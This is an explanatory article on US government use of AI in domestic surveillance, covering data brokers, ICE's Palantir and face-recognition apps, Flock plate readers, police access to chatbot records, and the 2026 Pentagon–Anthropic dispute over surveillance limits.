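# Government use of AI for domestic surveillance and public concern about it

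## What domestic surveillance is and where AI enters it

Domestic surveillance is a government's collection or analysis of information about people inside its own country. It includes a detective's wiretap on one suspect, a roadside camera that logs every passing number plate, and phone location records that an intelligence agency buys from a data broker (a company that trades in personal records). Artificial intelligence is important mainly for analyzing the data once agencies have it. Agencies have long gathered more than their staff could read, and software can now do much of the reading.

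Several US agencies conduct domestic surveillance. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense, intercepts communications, officially those of foreigners. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates crimes and gathers domestic intelligence. The Department of Homeland Security includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which finds and deports people who have no right to stay. Many of the country's thousands of local police forces have their own cameras and number-plate readers. *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (Schneier and Cohn, 2026) argues that methods the government first defended as counterterrorism have become routine for police and ICE.

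### Why the words are disputed

Hardly anyone in the American debate defends "mass domestic surveillance" under that name. When the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude model for it, the department's chief technology officer answered that law and policy already forbade it. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for tighter surveillance rules, objected in Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that such assurances don't settle what the phrase covers. Each of its three words is hard to apply in some cases.

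The term *surveillance* is hardest to apply when an agency buys data. Congress defined "electronic surveillance" in the *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (FISA), and all four parts of the definition involve a device that picks up the contents of a communication or, where a person can reasonably expect privacy, other information. An agency that buys a year of location records has not tapped or installed anything. According to Patel, the Pentagon does not count such purchases as mass domestic surveillance. Patel would judge by the outcome, since the government holds the records either way. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, confirmed in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that buying from brokers is currently lawful, so the disagreement is over whether to call it surveillance and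 whether the law should change.

Domestic surveillance can be hard to separate from foreign surveillance. If a woman in Ohio emails a cousin in Karachi whose account the NSA is monitoring, the NSA collects her message too. It calls this collection "incidental", and the government does not treat it as domestic surveillance because the cousin was the target, as Patel explains in a companion article, Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. The NSA had close to 350,000 foreign targets in 2025 and has refused to estimate how many Americans' messages it collected this way, so outsiders cannot tell whether the number is small or large.

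*Mass* surveillance is surveillance of large numbers of people without individual suspicion. Schneier and Cohn contrast a wiretap on one person with tapping the internet's main cables or gathering telephone metadata (who called whom, and when) in bulk. A practice of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), a Pentagon spy agency, is harder to classify. The DIA told Congress in January 2021 that it receives phone-location data from around the world, which another agency buys with DIA money. It moves the American data points into a separate database, which staff may search only with approval from the agency's lawyers, compliance office and senior leaders. They had given approval five times in two and a half years. This is mass surveillance if the harm lies in holding the data, since nobody in the database was under suspicion when the data came in. If the harm lies in looking at the data, the label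 fits less well, since the agency made only five searches.

A fourth term, *U.S. person*, determines whom many surveillance rules protect. Under FISA, it covers US citizens, lawful permanent residents, American companies, and associations made up largely of citizens and permanent residents. It includes a US citizen on holiday in Paris but not a French student living in Boston on a visa, though watching the student would be domestic surveillance in any ordinary sense. Many of the people ICE looks for also live in the US without being U.S. persons. Foreigners abroad have even less protection. In *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans*, Kristina Irion, a law scholar in Amsterdam, calls for international rules against AI-powered mass surveillance.

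### Four ways to get the data

A government can use a warrant, subpoena or other legal order to compel a company to hand over records. Someone outside the investigating team often has to approve the demand, and the company can contest it. Since the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling in *Carpenter v. United States*, police have generally needed a warrant to make a phone company disclose a week of a customer's past locations.

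It can *intercept* communications in transit by tapping a single telephone line or by placing equipment on a cable that carries millions of people's traffic.

The government can buy personal data, which intelligence agencies call "commercially available information". Much of it comes from smartphone apps and online advertising. Code inside an app sends out the phone's location, and the automated auctions that fill advertising space on a web page also track the page's visitors. Brokers collect this data and resell it. When the ODNI Senior Advisory Group (2022), a panel of outside advisers to the Director of National Intelligence, surveyed the market, LexisNexis alone was advertising more than 84 billion records from over 10,000 sources. Patel notes that US Special Operations Command, according to the news site Motherboard, bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than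 98 million downloads worldwide.

The government can also *record what is public*, including faces and number plates in the street, posts on social media, and court and property files. It usually doesn't need a warrant for this, on the old reasoning that police officers need not look away from what any passer-by can see.

The agencies' own rules blur the last two routes. They define "publicly available" information to include whatever the public can get "by subscription or purchase", so a purchased record of someone's movements falls into the same class as a newspaper article. The rules also tell agencies to prefer the least intrusive method that works, and they rank public information as the least intrusive kind. The advisory group concluded that agencies are "essentially encouraged" to buy. It added that the government could never have compelled billions of people to carry tracking devices,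 but can now buy the data from devices they carry by choice. It also said that a buyer could use such data to identify everyone who attended a protest.

These were advisers to the intelligence agencies who had "no doubt" that the data were valuable for intelligence and did not want purchases banned. Their discomfort is therefore more telling than the same complaint from a civil-liberties group. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, released a declassified version of their report in June 2023 and said in ODNI's *DNI Haines Statement on Declassified Report on Commercially Available Information* (2023) that her office was considering the recommendations.

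### Collecting and analysing

Obtaining data is a separate step from analyzing them, and American intelligence rules have not always counted the first step as collection. Until 2016, the Pentagon's manual treated information as "collected" only once an agency officially accepted it for use, so a message could sit unread in a government database without counting as collected. The Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet* (2016) announced a new definition under which collection happens on receipt, so protections for U.S. persons now start earlier. The same revision lengthened the time agencies may keep unreviewed material from 90 days to as much as five years, or 25 years for some data that they pick up incidentally while targeting people abroad.

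*Gathering Intelligence* (2019), a law-journal article, shows that other agencies' manuals define "collection", "acquisition" and "targeting" in their own ways. A Defense Intelligence Agency legal handbook tells analysts to begin by adjusting their vocabulary, because the ordinary meanings of words could mislead them. The Intercept (2014) took that as proof of deliberate deception. It may only be a lawyer's honest warning to colleagues, but either way, an official who denies "collecting" something may be using the word in a sense the listener doesn't know.

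AI enters mostly at the analysis stage. For example, an agency may already hold phone recordings, street-camera footage and purchased location data. Speech recognition turns the recordings into text that an analyst can search. Face-recognition software converts each face in the footage into a string of numbers and finds the closest matches in a collection of identity photographs. Linking software joins records that share a detail, so a phone located at the same address every night is linked to the name of the person who lives there. A language model condenses the resulting file to a page. Finally, a scoring program ranks the people in the files by some measure of interest, and an officer starts with the highest-ranked. A wrong match at an early step will usually remain through the later ones, and the summary containing it will read as smoothly as a correct one.

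Some of these methods are years old. ICE has used FALCON-SA, a tool from the software company Palantir, to link people across government and commercial databases. Such tools typically needed a shared identifier, such as a name or phone number. Patel reports that language models can also link records without one, using what a person writes and how they write it. Putting names to supposedly anonymous data doesn't require AI either. Journalists at the New York Times obtained 50 billion location points from 12 million phones and, using public information, started identifying the owners within minutes.

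It is hard to establish how far the agencies have gone in using AI because this work is almost entirely secret. In *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance*, Bang and Gallagher describe a growing use of AI on purchased data. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, by the London campaign group Privacy International, lists mapping relationships, predicting movements and picking out targets among the likely uses.

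AI can help with collection too. Patel expects that it could let the NSA select many more foreign targets, which would also bring in more messages between Americans and those targets. Still, the existing rules fit the analysis stage worst, because many of them apply when data is acquired and sort it by how sensitive each item looks. ODNI (2024), the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, has acknowledged that records that seem harmless individually can raise serious privacy concerns once there are enough of them and the tools for analyzing them are good enough.

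### Three earlier controversies

In the mid-1970s a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies' activities against Americans. Its report, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters over twenty years and built a computerised index of almost 1.5 million names from them. The NSA had obtained millions of private telegrams. FBI headquarters had more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, and the Army had files on an estimated 100,000 people. The FBI investigated the NAACP, the civil-rights organisation, for over 25 years, although a report in the first year had found that the NAACP tended to avoid Communist activities. Army agents went to a Halloween party for primary-school children in Washington because they suspected that a local dissident might be there.

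The committee found that programmes repeatedly began with a narrow aim, such as catching foreign spies, and widened until witnesses compared them to vacuum cleaners. It also found that nobody had stopped them because the targets of secret surveillance, unlike people the government prosecutes, might never learn of it and so could not go to court. The committee asked for legislation to tighten controls, and in 1978 Congress passed FISA, which required a judge's approval for most foreign-intelligence wiretaps inside the country and regular reports to the House and Senate intelligence committees.

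In January 2002, in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, opened an Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral. Its central project, Total Information Awareness, was meant to find traces of terrorist planning in very large bodies of data. *Total Information Awareness Programs* (Belasco, 2003), written for Congress, records that the project became controversial late that year. In its *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), DARPA changed "Total" to "Terrorism", explaining that the old name had given some people the impression of a system for compiling dossiers on citizens. DARPA said that its tests used only lawfully obtained intelligence or invented data. It argued that the project was needed because the volume of information had outgrown "un-aided humans" and hiring more of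 them might not help. The office's projects included speech-to-text, translation, automatic summaries, link discovery and face recognition, which make up most of the AI technologies used in surveillance today.

Congress cut off funding for the Terrorism Information Awareness (TIA) program in September 2003. "The lights are out," Senator Ron Wyden said in Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003). But the statute, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism and left the details to a classified annex. Agencies could deploy those tools only in military operations abroad, or in intelligence work wholly overseas or wholly against non-citizens. DARPA kept its speech and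 translation research, and Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) reported that comparable data-mining research was continuing elsewhere in government. The protest closed an office and blocked one domestic use, but development of much of the technology continued out of public view.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including the numbers at both ends and the times. Congress first reformed the programme and later shut it down. The NSA had struggled to show that it produced results. Ball (2026), who worked on the Snowden stories for the Guardian, recalls in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that all the agency could show for billions of dollars was uncovering a single $8,500 donation to a Somali militant group. Ball says the NSA was gathering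 far more than it could analyse. The reform also dealt with only one way of getting data. Patel argues that agencies now buy the same sort of bulk records, and more revealing ones, on a far greater scale. The general claim is well supported, but the scale is harder to confirm because the Pentagon has not disclosed how much it buys.

By 2026 the Pentagon was putting commercial language models on its classified networks, and the debate had shifted to who decides what the software may do with the data. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* set out the main answers. The Pentagon wants to use AI for essentially any lawful purpose. Anthropic holds that a supplier may refuse some uses, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI-driven mass surveillance is legal only where the law "has not yet caught up" with the technology. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy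 institute, objected to both positions because he thinks a democracy should not want either the Pentagon or a company writing these rules. Those who agree with him mostly want legislatures to write them.

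## How US agencies and police use AI on people's data today

Federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI systems. In its 2025 inventory, published in January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) rated 35 law-enforcement uses "high impact", according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). A system is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and the agency must manage its risks more strictly. The FBI listed 19 uses in 2024 and 50 in 2025, nine of them high-impact, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

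The inventories have large gaps. They exclude intelligence agencies' systems, and the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, withheld some of its entries. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have not met even the minimal standards the Trump administration set. Contracts, leaked manuals and court testimony fill some of these gaps, but they provide far more information about ICE than about the FBI.

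### Palantir's software at ICE

Palantir supplies ICE with several connected products. Agents have kept their investigation files in one of them, Investigative Case Management, for years. In 2025 ICE ordered an addition called ImmigrationOS, under a contract that Fortune (2026) puts at $30 million through 2027. The announced functions of ImmigrationOS are deciding whom to pursue first, tracking people who leave the country on their own, and handling the logistics of immigration cases.

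ICE invited no competing bids, saying the work was urgent and only Palantir could do it. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) argue in *From Records to Raids* that ICE depends on Palantir partly because of its own earlier purchases, so the same reasoning could justify giving Palantir every future contract.

The Palantir product most directly tied to arrests is an app called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement). 404 Media's *'ELITE'* describes the app based on internal ICE material that the news site obtained. The app shows officers a map of potential deportation targets and lets them open a dossier on each person, which includes a "confidence score" for the person's current address. ICE uses the map to find places where many people it might detain could be living.

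DHS describes the same tool much more modestly. According to its inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* (ELITE), commercial language models extract hard-to-read addresses from rap sheets and warrants, and officers check the results before acting on them. DHS expected the tool to save officers time and give them better leads. The department first presumed that ELITE was high-impact, then decided it wasn't, because the output was only "normalized address data".

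Both accounts could be accurate, because DHS was describing the language model inside ELITE and 404 Media was describing the whole app, including its map and scores. Officers use the whole app, so a rating that considers only the address reader leaves out the part that helps them decide where to go. A passage from 404 Media's article, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, describes ELITE as a "targeting tool" for "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets", which is hard to reconcile with a tool for tidying up addresses.

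The sources of ELITE's data are only partly documented. DHS names one, ICE's Enforcement Integrated Database, and mentions others without listing them. 404 Media's material shows that ELITE also receives addresses from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Fortune and the digital-rights group EFF connect these addresses to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, which HHS oversees.

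ICE also gets personal data from brokers, and it is still adding to these sources. *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) describes records indicating that ICE wants to load LexisNexis data into a Palantir system. In September 2026, ICE gave a disputed surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters, which also sells personal records, according to *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026).

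Five ICE officials said that the Palantir app ELITE comes standard on every deportation officer's phone (Loftus, 2026, *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*). ICE had just added more than 12,000 employees in a hurried recruitment drive, and one of the new officers said that recruits could open the app before their background checks were finished. These accounts come from anonymous officials, and DHS did not answer Loftus's questions. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior DHS official, said on the record that ELITE had skipped the department's usual privacy review. DHS has not published a privacy assessment for the app.

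ICE also uses a language model to summarize each tip the public submits through its website, so that analysts can find the urgent ones faster, according to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. DHS rates this use as not high-impact either.

### The face-recognition app

Mobile Fortify lets an officer in the street photograph someone's face, fingerprints or identity document with a phone. The phone sends the image to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another part of DHS, whose software compares it with government records. The officer sees possible matches, with names and other personal details. DHS's inventory entry, *Mobile Fortify*, lists the app's purpose as confirming identities quickly when officers have little information. According to a July 2025 headline in 404 Media, the app uses a collection of 200 million images.

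DHS does rate this app high-impact. ICE began using it on 20 May 2025, before finishing the checks meant to come first. When the inventory came out about eight months later, DHS still marked the pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment and the appeal process as "in-progress".

People can't decline a facial recognition scan by ICE, according to an internal DHS document described in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. The government keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens. Biometric Update reported that it keeps them even when the search finds no match, in a database designed for screening travelers at the border.

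ICE has not published a privacy assessment specifically for the app. It relies on a 2019 assessment of the Enforcement Integrated Database, which discussed biometric data only for people ICE already knew about. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, and other organizations objected, saying that DHS's own preliminary analysis had called for a full assessment.

A version for local police is coming or already in use. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project cites a DHS privacy document that gives 24 September 2025 as the launch date of an app for local officers who help with immigration enforcement. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported a plan to give it to potentially more than a thousand agencies. Biometric Update reported that ICE's privacy office judged the existing paperwork sufficient for three years, but that lawmakers investigating Mobile Fortify want a separate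 assessment.

### From a map to an arrest in Woodburn, Oregon

One lawsuit shows how ICE used these tools in an actual operation. On 30 October 2025, ICE arrested a woman the court calls M-J-M-A- in Woodburn, a farming town with a large Latino population. She was originally from Mexico and was on her way to work, according to her *Petitioner's Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). ICE officers testified about the operation that December, and Judge Mustafa Kasubhai drew on their testimony in an opinion of 27 February 2026. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes the steps of the operation.

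ICE's Portland office sent a team to an apartment complex based on what it called "intelligence". In court, an officer described ELITE as "kind of like Google Maps", with marks for people who had an "immigration nexus". That term could mean little more than past contact with the immigration authorities, and it could cover people who had come legally and later become citizens.

In a group chat, one officer called the complex "target rich" because several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal record or some connection to immigration. Agents read out number plates at random, and a colleague looked them up in a database. A man got into a white van whose plate belonged to someone on a target list, so the team followed it, though nobody had checked that he was the owner.

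During the arrests, an officer photographed M-J-M-A- and ran the picture through Mobile Fortify. The app returned a "similar person", but the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not" and tried another photograph, which brought up someone else. ICE arrested her anyway and took her the same day to a detention center in Tacoma, Washington, 144 miles away.

The published accounts don't establish which records made the complex appear on the map, or whether M-J-M-A- was in ELITE at all. The confirmed match was between a van and its owner, and M-J-M-A- was among the people officers found when they acted on that match.

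ICE arrested more than 30 people in Woodburn in one day. Lawyers reached only five of them, and all five were released after courts found their detentions unlawful, according to OPB's *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful* (2025). Nobody outside the government has been able to check how ICE selected the others.

Kasubhai concluded that ICE had been "casting dragnets" over towns where it expected to find farmworkers. The government pointed to a January 2026 memo in which ICE's acting director told agents to record why a person was likely to escape before they could get a warrant, but Kasubhai doubted that agents were following it. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* records that the court's order bars warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon unless agents judge that the particular person is likely to escape before they can get a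 warrant. The order leaves ICE free to keep using both apps. The government appealed in April 2026, and in June the judge made the case a class action, according to Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

The officers' testimony is the strongest public evidence about ELITE because they gave it under oath. One said that the app's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate", but that is an impression, and DHS has published no error rate. Another agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. A team with a daily target has less reason to drop a doubtful lead, so the software's accuracy may matter less than how officers handle doubtful leads.

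### Phones, social media and bank records

ICE has also bought databases of phone locations, spyware and drones, NDTV reported. One of its location products, Webloc, lets an analyst draw a shape on a map, see which phones were inside it at a given time, and track a phone to its overnight location. The location data comes from brokers.

In September 2023, the DHS inspector general reported that ICE, CBP and the Secret Service had bought phone-location data without first completing the required privacy assessments, and that one CBP employee had used the data to track coworkers. The report predates the current products, but the agencies were already breaking their own rules when they had far fewer tools.

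In 2025, ICE planned to hire contractors to monitor social media continuously and turn what they found into leads within set deadlines. The plan might use technology from companies including Palantir, Clearview AI, which sells face searches, and ShadowDragon, which sells social-media searches, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

Some reported uses are not limited to immigrants. Border Patrol units analyze Americans' financial activity and other data and pass tips to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime, according to a 404 Media investigation summarized by Cushing (2026) on the technology site Techdirt. If so, police could pull over drivers because of their spending patterns, and the drivers might never learn why.

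Other claims are still before the courts. *Advocates Sue Trump Administration Over Secret Dossiers on ICE Watchers* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that DHS secretly gathered personal data on people who documented ICE operations. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) covers a case in Maine, where court records show how ICE's records on a person can feed into CBP's screening at the border. The claim that DHS uses this link to punish observers is still an allegation.

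### Pooling tax, benefit and immigration records

Other agencies already hold much of the information ICE wants, which people provided for other reasons. In March 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another, for the stated purpose of finding waste and fraud. Several of the largest transfers since then have served immigration enforcement.

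For decades, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) encouraged immigrants without legal status to file taxes by keeping their details confidential. In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to give ICE the addresses of people under criminal investigation. ICE sent 1.28 million names that summer, and the IRS returned addresses for about 47,000. Tax law lets the IRS help in such cases only if the requesting agency first supplies the person's address, a rule meant to stop agencies from using tax files to find people. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly suspended the sharing in November 2025 and found in February 2026 that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times, because ICE's requests had lacked proper addresses. That same month an appeals court declined to block the agreement in a separate lawsuit, so the courts had not settled whether the sharing was legal.

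In June 2025, HHS officials gave DHS data on Medicaid enrollees in several states. Twenty states sued, and in August Judge Vince Chhabria barred DHS from using their Medicaid data for immigration enforcement. In December he allowed HHS to share basic details such as addresses and birth dates starting in January 2026, but not health records. Oregon was one of the twenty states, so the ban covered its Medicaid records on the day of the Woodburn arrests. It is unclear from the reporting on ELITE whether the app contained any of those records.

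The third pool also covers citizens. Benefit offices have long used SAVE, a DHS system, to check immigrants' status. In 2025 the department connected it to Social Security records and let states check people in bulk. Texas ran more than 18 million registered voters through it and announced 2,724 "potential noncitizens". County officials soon found people on the list who had already proved their citizenship. A voter wrongly flagged because of an out-of-date federal record can get a letter demanding documents and lose their registration if they miss it.

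The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, a law about combining records in this way, requires a formal agreement between the agencies. They must also notify people and let them check the information before acting against them. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public agreement for ELITE and no sign that anyone had received notice. They add that it's unclear whether the Act applies to ELITE.

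### Flock's number-plate network

Local police run the largest system that most Americans pass every day. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, leases roadside cameras to police departments, neighborhood associations and businesses, and says it works with more than 5,000 police agencies. Each camera photographs passing vehicles. Software reads the plate and records the make, color and details such as a roof rack or bumper sticker, so an officer can search for a vehicle without knowing its plate. The system also alerts police when a stolen or wanted car goes by. Flock deletes images after 30 days by default.

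The cameras have a wider reach because departments share them. A police force that joins Flock's national search lets other members search its cameras and can search theirs in return. The system logs the reason an officer enters for a search, but no judge is involved and the town that owns the camera doesn't approve each search.

Those logs are public records in many states, and they are the best evidence of who has used the network. In May 2025, 404 Media found more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had run for federal agencies or for reasons that appeared to concern immigration. ICE had no contract with Flock at the time, but it could ask local officers to run searches. Flock later admitted that it had also given CBP and an investigative branch of ICE direct access in pilot programs, and it paused those programs in August 2025. In November 2025, EFF reported on 12 million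 searches by more than 3,900 agencies and found that more than 50 of those agencies had run searches connected to protests.

One search shows why the typed reason is a weak safeguard. That same May, a sheriff's office in Texas searched for a woman using more than 83,000 cameras across the country, including cameras in states where abortion is legal. The officer's stated reason was that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but documents released later showed that deputies had opened a "death investigation" into the fetus and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her.

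Police credit Flock with finding stolen cars, missing people and murder suspects in many individual cases. The company also claims that its technology helps solve about 10 percent of reported crime in the United States, based on a study its own employees wrote. Flock has drawn opposition from both parties, and some cities have ended their contracts with it. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), Jason Koebler of 404 Media describes surveillance contractors in general as "a way to sidestep warrant requirements". Whether that description fits plate readers such as Flock's is contested, because they record what any passer-by can see.

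### Chatbot conversations

AI companies sell software to agencies and also hold records that agencies want. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and sometimes their crimes, and the companies store many of those conversations. Under OpenAI's policy, US police need a warrant to get the content of a chat, but a subpoena can be enough for account details such as a name or payment record.

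In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data. DHS investigators in Maine were looking for the administrator of a child-abuse website. The suspect had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and had shared some harmless prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes. The warrant required OpenAI to identify whoever had typed them and hand over that person's other conversations. The agents had already identified the suspect from other clues, so the chats were supporting evidence.

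That warrant began with particular prompts and led to one account. It would also be technically possible to make a company use a language model to search everyone's conversations for a subject, such as plans for a certain protest, without matching exact words. This would resemble a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify every phone that was in a given place, but the search would be for a topic instead of a location.

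The known number of government demands for user data is small. OpenAI reported 71 in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information from 132 accounts. Those figures exclude national-security orders, which companies may report only in broad ranges. ChatGPT has also grown a great deal since then.

OpenAI sends far more information to the authorities on its own initiative. In the first half of 2025 it sent about 75,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, which passes them to police. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, but doesn't require them to look for it. Reports about violence are voluntary. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its software flags users who seem to be planning to hurt others, that staff review those chats, and that the company may tell police if it sees an imminent threat of serious physical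 harm.

OpenAI came under pressure to report more users to the police after a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The company had banned the shooter's account the previous June over violent content. Its staff had debated calling the police, but the company decided that the messages didn't meet its threshold for doing so. After Canadian ministers demanded an explanation, OpenAI loosened the threshold and told them that it would have reported the account under the new rules.

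## The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon, Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies that sell AI models to the government usually attach terms of use that can forbid certain kinds of work. In early 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two such restrictions, one of them on mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused, and within a week the Pentagon had formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the designation unprecedented.

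The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin reviewed the emails, memos and sworn statements, is the fullest public account of the dispute. The two sides agree on most of the chronology but disagree about what it means.

### From the contract to the deadline

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI got agreements with the same maximum value.

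Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its ordinary ones, allowing, for example, the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that pick and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic's main stated objection to such weapons was that Claude wasn't reliable enough yet.

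In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. From 4 December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

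On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier in a memo on AI strategy, which ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's contracts for AI services. The passage was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The same month, Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and AI weapons in democracies. By February, newspapers were covering the negotiations.

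Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He then said that if Anthropic had not accepted the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, it might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats implied that Claude was both dangerous to the military and indispensable to it, a contradiction that later counted against the government in court.

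On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the request. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies like the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military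 contracts, such as their own accounting.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

The negotiations with Anthropic nevertheless continued. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the formal designation the same day, in letters from Hegseth dated 3 March. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

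### What each side says the talks broke down over

Anthropic and the Pentagon both say the lawful-use clause was the sticking point, but they disagree about what Anthropic was asking for and which options the Pentagon wanted to preserve.

The Pentagon explained its reasons mainly in a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March. According to Michael, Anthropic wanted to restrict the department more tightly than the law does and asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He said the company then used the private talks for publicity and, during active military operations, questioned a use of Claude that its contract clearly allowed.

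The record complicates two of these charges. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a meeting on 4 December, where Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because Anthropic could see the phone call as flexibility, while a commander would see an operation that could not proceed until a private company answered.

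An Anthropic executive had commented on the military operation to one of the Pentagon's software vendors. The record before Lin didn't show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Anthropic took no steps to stop the use of Claude in the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to it.

The Pentagon has said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It refused to put that in the contract partly on principle, because of a disagreement about who sets limits on the military. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible with surveillance of Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". It also warned that Claude might collect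 more information about U.S. persons than the user intended.

On 4 March the news site The Information published a leaked memo that Amodei had sent to Anthropic's staff on the night of OpenAI's announcement. Amodei wrote that near the end of the talks the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". He found this suspicious because the phrase described exactly the use that worried Anthropic most. Press reports at the time said the data included Americans' search histories, movements and card payments.

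This is Anthropic's account, from a memo that also accused the Pentagon and OpenAI of telling "straight up lies". Amodei later apologized for the memo's tone. The account does fit how Patel describes the Pentagon's use of the term "mass surveillance", which excludes buying data in bulk. An official who uses the term that way could sincerely promise never to conduct mass surveillance and still want Claude to search a purchased database of Americans' movements, even though Anthropic would have regarded that search as what the promise was supposed to prevent.

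### The companies that accepted the clause

Hegseth was right that he had other vendors. Axios reported on 23 February, the day before his meeting with Amodei, that xAI had accepted a lawful-use standard for putting its Grok model on classified systems. OpenAI accepted a lawful-use clause on 27 February. OpenAI said its contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance. Critics questioned whether the text did so, and the company revised the wording within days.

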